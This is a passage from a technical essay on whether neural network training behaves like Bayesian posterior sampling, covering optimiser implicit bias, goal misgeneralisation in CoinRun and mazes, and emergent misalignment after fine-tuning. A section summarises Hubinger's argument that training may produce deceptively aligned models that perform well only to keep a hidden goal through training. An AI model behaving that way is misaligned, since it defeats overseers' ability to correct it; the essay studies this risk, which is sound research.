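A small-volume solution can also generalise better than a large-volume one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on different amounts of data within the same loss landscape. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reaches 97.7% test accuracy, while one trained on only 60 of them reaches 67.5%. Both fit the 60 images, but on the loss for those images alone, the low-loss region around the first network is much smaller. Training on the 60 images ends in the larger region, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

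As the dataset grows, nearly all the regions shrink. They shrink fastest for networks that fit the new examples badly, and many of those regions disappear. On the image tasks, the network that training found at each dataset size had a larger volume than the networks trained on more data. The posterior over exact fits changes similarly, because a function's prior mass stays the same while new examples rule out its more common competitors.

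Huang and colleagues had observed something related on a toy problem in which the natural boundary between two classes is a circle. When they moved the classes so close together that the circle had almost no margin, SGD no longer found it and instead produced irregular boundaries around individual points.

The pattern has exceptions. On modular arithmetic and a two-dimensional spiral problem, networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had a larger volume than the network that training found, though the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that many small regions may add up to a large total on these problems. In modular arithmetic, the local volume also shrank steadily while the network grokked. The entropy maps can still be right to favour generalising networks, because they count all the weight settings and not just those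 around one network.

### Do bad starts need an adversary?

Nobody normally trains a network on random labels before the real task, or rewards it for failing on held-out images. A defender of the volume hypothesis can add that the usual combination of augmentation, L2 regularisation and momentum removed the effect of the random labels completely. Scherlis and Belrose's weaker version of the hypothesis also depends on a random start, since it relies on the initialisation to treat different basins fairly. They split the odds of ending in low-loss region A instead of B into two parts:

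log [P_OPT(A) / P_OPT(B)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [density ratio]

The first term on the right compares the prior masses of the two regions. The density ratio measures how much more strongly training concentrates on A than on B, relative to those masses. For sets of functions that fit the data, it equals A's selection ratio divided by B's. If the initial weights are drawn from the prior, the density ratio starts at 1, and the volume hypothesis holds only if it stays small compared with the ratio of volumes. Pretraining concentrates the density around one point before the second stage begins, so the density ratio can outweigh even a volume difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude.

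A critic can reply that guess-and-check sampling draws from the same distribution whatever the network's starting weights, so any dependence on them is already a departure from the posterior. Training in stages also produces non-random starting weights without an adversary, for example when a company updates yesterday's model with today's data.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of a dataset until it converged, then on all of it, and compared it with a network trained on all the data from random weights. On CIFAR-10, the two-stage network scored lower with both Adam (74.4% against 78.0%) and SGD (51.7% against 56.2%). On CIFAR-100 with Adam, it scored 35.0% against 41.4%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the two networks scored almost equally with Adam. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, was hardly affected. Even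 a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower the final score.

Bayesian updating on half the data and then on the rest gives the same posterior as updating on all of it at once. So at least one of the two training procedures must depart from the posterior, even without random labels or poison. But the accuracy gaps are only a few points, far smaller than those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and would be compatible with a sampler that is only approximately Bayesian.

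L2 regularisation improved the two-stage networks but did not close the gap. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed it, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights were only weakly correlated with those from the first stage. A quicker remedy was to multiply all the weights by a factor such as 0.6 and add a little noise before the second stage. As in Peleg and Hein's experiments, the scale of the starting weights affects where training ends, independently of the function they compute.

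Ash and Adams showed that ordinary staged training can generalise worse. They measured accuracy, training time, gradients and weights, but not volumes, so their results don't establish that staged training ends in regions with less posterior mass.

Pretraining can also help a network generalise. Ash and Adams found that when only a small part of a dataset was available, a network pretrained on another dataset often did better than one started from random weights. This fits the MNIST comparison, in which the network trained on 60,000 images had a small volume on the loss for 60 of them but generalised far better. Pretraining can lead to a solution that a sampler with only the small dataset would rarely draw, and that solution may be better than the typical one.

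## One dataset, several optimisers

Liu and colleagues changed the starting weights and kept the same optimiser. Another experiment is to change the optimiser while drawing the starting weights from the same distribution. The posterior does not depend on the optimiser, so if SGD and Adam reliably end at different functions, at least one of them is not sampling from it. This comparison takes much less compute than guess-and-check because it doesn't require estimating the posterior. But it does not show which optimiser departs from the posterior, and two optimisers that agree may both depart from it in the same way.

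### One training point, two answers

A linear classifier with two weights can show the effect. It labels a point x + when w·x is positive and − otherwise. Suppose the training set is the single point (3, 1), labelled +. Both weights start at zero, and training lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−w·x)).

The downhill direction of this loss is always a positive multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent moves along (3, 1). Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so it moves along (1, 1). It is a simplified form of Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Adam adds a tiny constant ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The first weight's gradient is always three times the second's, and the division cancels that factor, so Adam also moves along (1, 1) as long as ε is negligible.

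Both classifiers fit the training point, but they label the test point (1, −2) differently. Gradient descent's classifier, with direction (3, 1), outputs 3 − 2 = 1 and labels the point +. Sign descent's classifier, with direction (1, 1), outputs 1 − 2 = −1 and labels it −.

A posterior sampler with a round Gaussian prior does neither consistently. This prior makes every direction of w equally likely, and the training point rules out half of them. The angle between (3, 1) and (1, −2) is 81.9 degrees, so the share of the remaining directions that label the test point + is (180 − 81.9)/180, or about 54.5%.

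Starting at zero exaggerates the contrast. Suppose instead that the weights start at a random draw from the prior and training stops as soon as the point fits, as in most of the runs by Mingard and colleagues. Half of the starts already fit and do not move, and the others move only to the boundary. A similar calculation with angles gives a + in 52.3% of gradient descent runs and 44.9% of sign descent runs, both within ten percentage points of the posterior.

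Longer training brings the difference back, but how quickly depends on the optimiser. Suppose the initial weights have unit variance, barely fit the training point, and give the test point an output of −2.2, which is a typical size. Gradient descent changes the test label only once the training loss has fallen to about 2 × 10^-10. With a step size of 0.1, that takes about five billion steps. Sign descent doesn't slow down as the gradient shrinks, so it can move the test output by the same amount in 22 steps.

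### The margin that each optimiser maximises

Gradient descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent. Both move in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given step length, but they measure length differently. The table also includes coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

| Method | Length of a step | Final direction in the example | Label of (1, −2) |
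|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | (3, 1) | + |
| Sign descent | L∞ norm (largest entry) | (1, 1) | − |
| Coordinate descent | L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | (1, 0) | + |

Each final direction maximises a margin. The margin of a linear classifier is the smallest value of w·x over the training points, after reversing the sign of any point labelled − and scaling w to length 1. If length is measured by the L2 norm, (3, 1) has the larger margin, 3.16 against 2.83 for (1, 1). Under the L∞ norm, (1, 1) has the larger margin, 4 against 3.33.

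For gradient descent, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this holds for any dataset that a linear classifier can separate. The loss must be smooth and fall off exponentially, as the logistic loss does, and the step size must be constant and small enough. There is no weight decay, and any intercept counts as one more weight. From any starting point, the weights then grow as

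w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the direction with the largest L2 margin and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly, if at all. An example's influence on the gradient falls exponentially with its output. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest outputs come to dominate, and they determine the final direction.

For almost all datasets, the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t, so halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training long after the training error has reached zero can help. They also stress that the bias is specific to gradient descent and changes with adaptive methods such as Adam.

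According to *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Zhang and co-authors showed the corresponding result for Adam in 2024. In logistic regression on separable data, Adam converges to the direction with the largest L∞ margin. In 2025, Fan and co-authors analysed a wider family of steepest-descent methods for multiclass classification. The family includes spectral descent, which measures step length by the spectral norm of the weight change (its largest singular value) and maximises the margin in the same norm.

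For networks, the results are less definite. Vasudeva and colleagues cite one analysis that links sign descent to the L∞ margin and another that links both sign descent and the adaptive method RMSprop to the L2 margin. The constant ε may explain some of the differences among adaptive methods. Once the gradients are far smaller than ε, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent. A network's margin problem can also have several stationary points, so the margin an optimiser tends to maximise does not determine which function it reaches. These results also apply only to the end of very long training, which practical runs may never approach.

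### Small differences on ordinary test images

In 2017, Wilson and co-authors challenged the use of adaptive methods because they often generalise worse than SGD. This became a widely held view for image classifiers. Mingard and colleagues repeated their comparison of function counts on an easy task, classifying digits as even or odd, with Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta. All four distributions correlated well with the NNGP posterior. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

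Changing the batch size had similar effects. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Adam with batches of 32 resembled RMSprop with batches of 128, so the distribution depends on the batch size as well as the optimiser.

These settings all have the same posterior, but their average errors differ by up to 1.54 points. At least one setting must therefore distribute at least 0.77% of its probability differently from the posterior. The true difference could be larger, because two distributions can have the same average error and still put their probability on different functions. The result is still compatible with Mingard and colleagues' view that the optimiser is a second-order influence on ordinary test images.

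### Larger differences when a shortcut fails

Vasudeva and colleagues found larger differences on images that break a pattern in the training set. They first analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the cluster on the left.

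Gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, so the network uses only the first coordinate and its boundary is a straight line. Sign descent takes equal steps in both coordinates even when the gradient in the second is small. Units with positive output weights therefore end up pointing diagonally up or down. For units with negative output weights, the vertical steps alternate and cancel, which leaves them pointing left. Together, they give the bent boundary

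3x_1 + |x_2| = 0

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. In experiments with 5,000 training points and an ordinary classification loss, Adam also learned a bent boundary. Adam was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate on new points from the same clusters, depending on the setting.

Adam's advantage over SGD was much larger on digits with a coloured patch. During training, every 0 had a red patch in the corner and every 1 or 2 had a green one, so a network could use either the digit or the patch. At test time, Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours. The network trained with Adam classified 86% of these images correctly, compared with 66.6% for the one trained with SGD. If both networks fitted the training set and started from the same distribution, and the test set consists of recoloured digits, then at least one method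 departs from the posterior by at least 9.7% of the probability, which is half the gap between the two accuracies.

The selection ratio depends on the test set. On ordinary test images, the patch and the digit always indicate the same label, so a network that uses the patch and one that uses the digit can count as the same function. Adding recoloured images makes them count as different functions. The close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found on ordinary digits is therefore no evidence that the optimisers would also agree on altered ones.

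In another test, Vasudeva and colleagues joined a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. On the combination of digit and photograph that each network handled worst, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks relied heavily on the digit. After the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the figures rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. Both networks therefore contained much of the information about the photographs, though the one trained with Adam contained more. On four standard datasets with misleading features, including photographs of birds and online comments, Adam's advantage was again large for the worst group and slight on average.

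### Differences in what a network forgets

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimisers for the solutions they produce as well as for their speed. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels in a different order. They started SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from the same weights. Shampoo is similar to Adam, but also takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The team tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training on each version of MNIST when test error was lowest.

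After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three, and their hidden representations had a lower effective rank. Pascanu and colleagues attribute the advantage to less forgetting, since early stopping had already let each method do as well as it could on each new task. In a second test, networks learned MNIST two digits at a time. Those trained with Adam kept high accuracy only on the final pair, even with a smaller learning rate, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

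These are ordinary images from the earlier tasks, but they are outside the final stage's data. The posterior given only that data would be the same for every optimiser. But each optimiser starts the final stage from weights shaped by its own earlier training, so the experiment does not give selection ratios. It resembles Ash and Adams's staged training more than a comparison of runs initialised from the prior.

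Pascanu and colleagues also show that it can be arbitrary whether a bias is attributed to the optimiser or to the architecture. If each weight θ is written as φ|φ| and gradient descent adjusts φ, small weights move slowly, and training tends to leave many of them near zero. Multiplying each weight's gradient by |θ| produces the same behaviour without rewriting the weights. If θ has the same initial distribution in both versions, the prior over functions is also the same, so the posterior stays fixed while the trained networks become sparser.

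### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train models such as DeepSeek-V4, applies the idea of sign descent to whole matrices. If G is the gradient of a weight matrix, averaged over recent steps, and G = USVᵀ, where S contains the singular values, then Muon updates the weights by a multiple of UVᵀ. If the singular values of G are 3 and 1, Muon sets both to 1, just as sign descent did with the entries of (3, 1). In practice, it uses a fast approximation of UVᵀ.

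In matrix factorisation, gradient descent from a small start learns strong directions first, because their gradients are larger. Muon discards these differences in size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a version of Muon with exact singular values and no averaging over steps. In a linear network with one hidden layer, all directions grow at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first.

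Noise from small batches can partly restore the order, as Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential*. Suppose that a direction has remaining error a and that the gradient carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. The average of the sign is then

E[sign(a + noise)] = erf(a / (s√2))

Here erf is the error function, which is nearly linear near zero and levels off at ±1. When the noise is large compared with a, the average step is proportional to a, so stronger directions again grow faster. The theorem assumes the noise is equally strong in all directions and shrinks with the loss. The mechanism also works for some noise with infinite variance, because the sign limits the effect of any single step.

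The table applies their equations to the earlier example, in which two directions have target strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001. It gives the second direction's strength when the first is half learned.

| Training method | Second direction (target 1) |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.04 |
| Muon without averaging, full batch | 1.00 |
| Muon without averaging, large gradient noise | 0.32 |

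The noise restores only part of the ordering in a two-factor network, but it restores more in deeper networks. In the limit of many layers, the equation for noisy Muon becomes that of two-layer gradient descent, and the second direction would again be at 0.04. Jacobs and Burkholz also find that vision transformers and language models trained with smaller batches have representations of lower effective rank.

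The endpoint can still differ from gradient descent's. When each coefficient is a product of L weights and training starts near zero, the derived penalty behaves like the sum of |b|^(1 + 1/L), while gradient descent has an L1 penalty. In the regression problem 2b_1 + b_2 = 2, the penalty for L = 2 gives about (0.89, 0.22), between the L1 solution (1, 0) and the L2 solution (0.8, 0.4).

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the order of learning affects which function a network reaches. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image at a position that identified the digit, and trained a convolutional network with SGD or Muon. The pixel and the digit always agreed in training. When they were made to conflict, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the one trained with Muon did the reverse. On the digit alone, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy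 when the pixel was dim, and Muon did when it was bright. Methods like Adam and Muon therefore don't always resist shortcuts better than SGD, as Adam did on Vasudeva and colleagues' coloured patches. Learning strong features first is an advantage when the shortcut is the weaker feature.

Two further tasks measured generalisation to unseen combinations. In one, a linear network had to translate four symbols from seven input formats into seven output formats, after training on only 14 of the 49 format pairings. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training pairings perfectly. With SGD, the network also gave correct answers on the other 35, and its shared layer was approximately rank 4. With the simplified Muon, it mostly failed on them, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

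In the other task, a two-layer transformer predicted sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD it predicted steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, but with Muon it predicted steps of −2 poorly. Both tasks test generalisation beyond the training distribution. The simplified Muon failed on the translation task even with small batches, so batch noise does not always restore the simpler solution.

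### How much tuning can equalise

One objection to the claim that the choice of optimiser matters is that most comparisons use poorly matched settings. Mingard and colleagues' results offer some support for this. With Adam at a batch size of 512, quadrupling the learning rate lowered the average error from 2.67% to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% at a batch size of 128. The frequencies of the most common functions also became very similar at the two batch sizes. In principle, tuning can completely remove the difference between some methods. For example, Adam with a very large ε becomes SGD with momentum.

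But engineers usually tune for accuracy on ordinary validation data, which does little to constrain how a network behaves on other data. In the pixel experiment, ordinary validation images would contain both the digit and the pixel, so a network could reach high accuracy by using either. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and still found differences in forgetting. Even on ordinary data, two classifiers that are each 98% accurate can disagree on up to 4% of the images.

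Tuning also uses information about the right function from the validation set, which the posterior given the training set alone does not use. If two optimisers agree only after they have been tuned on validation data, the tuning may have produced the agreement. The reply is therefore strongest for average accuracy on familiar data, and much weaker as a defence of the claim that the training set, the architecture and the prior determine the outcome.

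### Do adaptive methods undo the architecture's bias?

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the volume hypothesis could explain why adaptive methods often generalise worse than SGD. They regard these methods as approximations to natural gradient descent, which measures a step by the change in the network's outputs rather than in its weights. Measuring steps this way would partly offset the advantage that simple functions get from occupying more of weight space, so the optimiser would find them less often.

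The proposal fits Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that Adam learns less linear boundaries than SGD. But Adam's networks also generalised better there, because the simplest pattern in the training data was not the most reliable one. Shampoo accounts for more of the interactions between weights than Adam does, which should bring it closer to natural gradient descent, yet in Pascanu and colleagues' experiment it produced lower-rank representations than SGD or AdamW. This counts against the proposal only if low rank is a fair measure of simplicity.

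The proposal also cannot explain every difference between optimisers. In the one-point example, the round prior gives every direction of the classifier the same probability, so Adam has no bias to undo. Yet Adam still labels the test point differently from gradient descent.

One could test the proposal directly by training many networks with Adam and SGD to the same training loss and comparing the posterior probabilities of the functions they reach. If adaptive methods undo the architecture's bias, Adam's functions should be less probable on average than SGD's. The four adaptive methods that Mingard and colleagues tested all correlated well with the posterior, so any such effect on ordinary digits is probably small. Repeating the test on Vasudeva and colleagues' recoloured digits would be more informative, because it would also measure how often a posterior sampler uses the patch instead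 of the digit.

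## Predicting which objective training will select

When a shortcut and the intended feature always agree in training, the choice of optimiser can affect which one a classifier uses. The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of labelled examples. In CoinRun, a platform video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and co-authors trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

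An objective here means only the outcome that an agent's actions reliably bring about, and even that can be hard to identify. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But an agent that goes right picks up many coins by accident, and a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

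### Posterior odds and the optimiser's correction

The log odds of two objectives among trained agents split into two parts, just as they did for regions of weight space:

log [P_OPT(right) / P_OPT(coin)] = log [P_B(right) / P_B(coin)] + log [r(right) / r(coin)]

"Right" stands for all the fitting functions that make an agent go right, and "coin" for all those that make it seek the coin. The selection ratio r of each set is the fraction of training runs that end in that set, divided by the set's posterior probability. If the optimiser behaves like a posterior sampler, both ratios are 1 and the second term on the right-hand side is zero.

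Suppose every function that fits the training data belongs to either the "go right" set or the "coin" set, and the posterior favours "go right" by 99 to 1. The table shows how much more strongly the optimiser must favour "coin" than the posterior does to change the outcome.

| Selection ratio of "coin" divided by that of "right" | Share of runs that end at "coin" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
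| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 9,801 | 99% |

The second term must therefore be below −log 99 to overturn the prediction, a correction of more than about 6.6 bits in favour of "coin". In the main digit experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the two probabilities of a common function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. If every function in the "coin" set had a selection ratio of at most ten, at most 10% of runs would end there and the prediction would hold. But the estimated probability of the rarer objective could still be ten times too low, which matters if that objective is the dangerous one.

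A set with 1% of the posterior may also consist of functions that are each too rare for Mingard and colleagues' experiment to measure. Raising that set's share to 50% would mean moving 49% of the probability. Given Peleg and Hein's accuracy gap, at least 13.5% would have to move to turn SGD's distribution into the posterior. That figure is a lower bound, so it neither establishes nor rules out a shift of 49%.

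### The case for predicting from the prior

Mingard, Joar Skalse and colleagues regard trained networks as approximately Bayesian. If they are right, we can predict which objective training will select by comparing how much of the weight space that fits the data leads to each candidate. Their argument depends on prior masses varying enormously. If one objective has a billion times the prior mass of another, correcting the Bayesian estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred makes almost no difference to the prediction.

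This argument is weakest when two objectives have similar prior mass. "Go right" and "reach the coin" may both be fairly simple for a network that processes images, and nobody has shown that their prior masses differ by many orders of magnitude. The agreement between SGD and the posterior also weakened when Mingard and colleagues randomised some labels, which made the posterior less concentrated. Ambiguous objectives could have the same effect.

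### High and low path dependence

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers models that all behave perfectly in training, but for different reasons. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal other than the intended one, and performs well only to get through training with that goal intact. It behaves the same in training as a model with the intended goal, so which model results depends on the biases of the training process. Hubinger analyses two ways those biases might work.

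If training is highly path dependent, different runs can produce very different models, and the likely ones are those that gradient descent can reach by short steps that each improve performance, as with staircase functions. A model starts with rough proxies for its task, such as going right, while it also learns about the world and eventually about its own training. Refining the proxies brings diminishing returns. Hubinger thinks that turning an existing proxy into a long-term goal is a small change that improves performance immediately, because a model that understands its training will then do whatever training rewards.

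When path dependence is low, similar training processes find essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger compares how many bits it takes to specify each model's goal. The intended goal may be complicated, while a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. A deceptive model needs extra computation to work out how to behave, but he doubts that training favours fast algorithms enough to prevent deception. He thinks low path dependence is slightly more likely, but he expects deception by default whether it is low or high.

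The simplicity argument is about the posterior odds, whereas the path argument is about the odds among trained models. If both are correct, deception is the likely outcome whichever kind of bias dominates. But neither argument gives the size of the effect. Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater" and is unsure whether the number is closer to 10 or 10,000. Ten bits would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 against alignment, which he thinks a fairly simple intervention might overcome. Ten thousand bits would mean odds of about 10^3,010 to 1.

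Hubinger cites grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence, by which he means that runs don't end at different models. But this is a separate question from whether training departs from the posterior. If the posterior splits evenly between two objectives, a perfect sampler ends at each of them half the time, which looks like high path dependence. If gradient descent finds the same low-rank matrix in every run and a sampler almost never does, path dependence is low but the prior fails to predict the outcome. Mingard and colleagues' results are evidence that we can predict how often each function appears, but they don't show that every run ends at the same one.

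### Simpler objectives and learning coefficients

Singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient λ, offers a way to estimate the posterior odds. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to a simple but misaligned solution u and a complex but aligned solution v. With n examples and average loss ℓ, the posterior log odds are, to leading order,

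log [p_n(u) / p_n(v)] = n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n

With little data, the posterior can favour the simpler solution even if the aligned one fits better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a specification of human values is likely to allow such shortcuts, even if aligned behaviour is the only optimum.

In CoinRun with the coin always at the right, the two objectives can fit equally well, so the first term vanishes and the odds are n raised to the power λ(v) − λ(u). If "go right" has a coefficient lower by 0.5, the odds in its favour, ignoring lower-order terms such as the prior's, are 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples and 1,000 to 1 at a million. More levels of the same kind therefore increase the posterior odds of the simpler objective. Levels that vary the coin's position can reverse this, because an agent that only goes right will miss some coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*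 (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD does not necessarily find the weights most probable under the posterior, but they defend the theory as a useful guide to how structure develops during training. They cite an experiment by Carroll and co-authors in which transformers had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Training first approached a generalising solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising one with a higher λ. The posterior would make a similar move as the dataset grew. The theory might still predict the order of solutions when selection ratios are far from 1, even though more training steps are not equivalent to more data, as grokking shows. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's correction for accessibility is one attempt to model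 the remaining difference.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable sequence in an agent that had to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere on the grid. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, fell sharply and the estimated λ rose.

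If training had stopped in the second phase, the agent would have had the wrong objective. The experiment supports the prediction that simple policies appear before complex ones. It does not measure how often training ends at each objective or each objective's posterior probability.

### Agents that differ only in their random seed

Di Langosco and co-authors also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably chose the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, and most could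 still navigate the maze competently.

Much of this variation came from the way computers store colour, in separate red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents that had a preference split roughly evenly. Agents' choices between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line.

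In this case the posterior odds follow from symmetry, without sampling. A network with independent, identically distributed first-layer weights treats the colour channels alike. If the training images were also symmetric between red and green, the posterior would give equal probability to detecting the line through either channel, and training would be equally likely to produce a network that uses either one. The colours of the walls and the agent may break the symmetry, but a posterior sampler would still produce a roughly even split, so the variation between seeds is not evidence against Bayesian sampling. The seed also determined the training levels, so the agents did not all learn from exactly the same data.

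Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. One case in 512 is compatible with a true frequency between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. The selection ratio for this behaviour would be at least 50 if its posterior probability were one in a million, but could be 1 if that probability were one in 500. The researchers also searched many measurements for outliers, so they were likely to find something unusual.

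Language models vary in a similar way. Hubinger cites *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, an early study in which McCoy and co-authors repeatedly fine-tuned (further trained) the language model BERT on the same data. Some of the models generalised almost identically and others very differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite D'Amour and co-authors, who found in several domains that a new seed could leave test performance the same but change performance on other kinds of input. A posterior sampler's results would also vary in this way if the data didn't determine how to generalise.

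These studies vary the seed but not the optimiser. The closest comparison of optimisers is Vasudeva and colleagues' test on recoloured digits, where classifiers trained with Adam and SGD differed in accuracy by almost 20 points. That test concerned which feature a classifier learns, not which goal an agent learns.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far beyond the examples it trains on. Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that they then behaved badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model that only wrote insecure code would also have fitted the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and co-authors later showed that datasets other than code can also cause broad misalignment. It also cites a 2026 argument by Soligo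 and co-authors that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to the training task.

The volume hypothesis would explain this if the general solution had more posterior mass than the narrow one. For fine-tuning, a natural prior is a Gaussian centred on the model's existing weights, which gives a weight change Δ a density proportional to exp(−‖Δ‖²/2σ²). One can then compare the two solutions by their norm efficiency and stability. Norm efficiency is how small a weight change achieves a given training loss, and it indicates the prior density at a solution. Stability is how slowly the loss rises when random noise disturbs the weights, and it indicates the width of the region around the solution.

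Neither measure is enough by itself. Suppose σ is 1, the general solution needs a weight change of length 10, and the narrow one needs a change of length 12. The prior density is then about 3.6 billion times higher at the general solution, but making the region around the narrow solution just 2% wider in each of 1,100 directions would almost cancel that advantage. Even if the general solution had more volume, this would not prove that fine-tuning samples from the posterior, because gradient descent also tends to find solutions near its starting point. Both accounts therefore predict that fine-tuning favours a solution that needs only a small change.

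Li and colleagues question whether fine-tuning produces a general tendency. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

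Averaging the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts hides variation between individual prompts. The scores came from another language model, whose ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. Still, switching the format of the training data between advice and code while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

Soligo and co-authors reported that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same internal "misalignment direction", with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found that the directions were highly similar across datasets in advice or chat format, but not between those datasets and code. In one model, the directions for medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the version trained on medical advice made that version more misaligned.

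Lazy training would produce a similar pattern, because a gradient step on one example then changes the outputs most for inputs that are similar to it under the tangent kernel. Li and colleagues measured distances between representations, not the kernel itself, so the resemblance is only suggestive. If it holds, "narrow" and "general" are two ends of a scale rather than separate solutions, and the existing weights determine how far the misalignment spreads.

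*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few aligned examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained this. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A prediction about which solution fine-tuning selects may therefore apply only to one format and one style of response.

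### Agents that generate their own data

In supervised learning, every run can use the same training set and therefore has the same posterior. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what data it sees. Two agents that explore differently early on collect different episodes, and conditioning on those episodes gives different posteriors. The posterior then depends on the path of training, although it was meant to be independent of that path.

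Elliott and colleagues define a generalised posterior for this setting:

p(w|D_n) ∝ exp(−nβ G_n(w)) φ(w)

Here φ is the prior over the weights w, β is a constant that acts like an inverse temperature, and G_n(w) is an estimate of the regret of the policy with weights w. Other policies may have collected the data, so the estimate weights each episode τ_i by how much more or less likely the policy w was to produce it:

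G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_(w_i)(τ_i)] g(τ_i)

Policy w_i collected episode τ_i, g(τ_i) is the episode's regret, and q is the episode's probability under a given policy. The environment's probabilities cancel, which leaves a product of ratios between action probabilities. The estimate is correct on average, but a few long episodes can dominate it. If policy w takes each recorded action with probability 0.9 and w_i took it with probability 0.6, an episode of 100 steps gets a weight of about 4 × 10^17.

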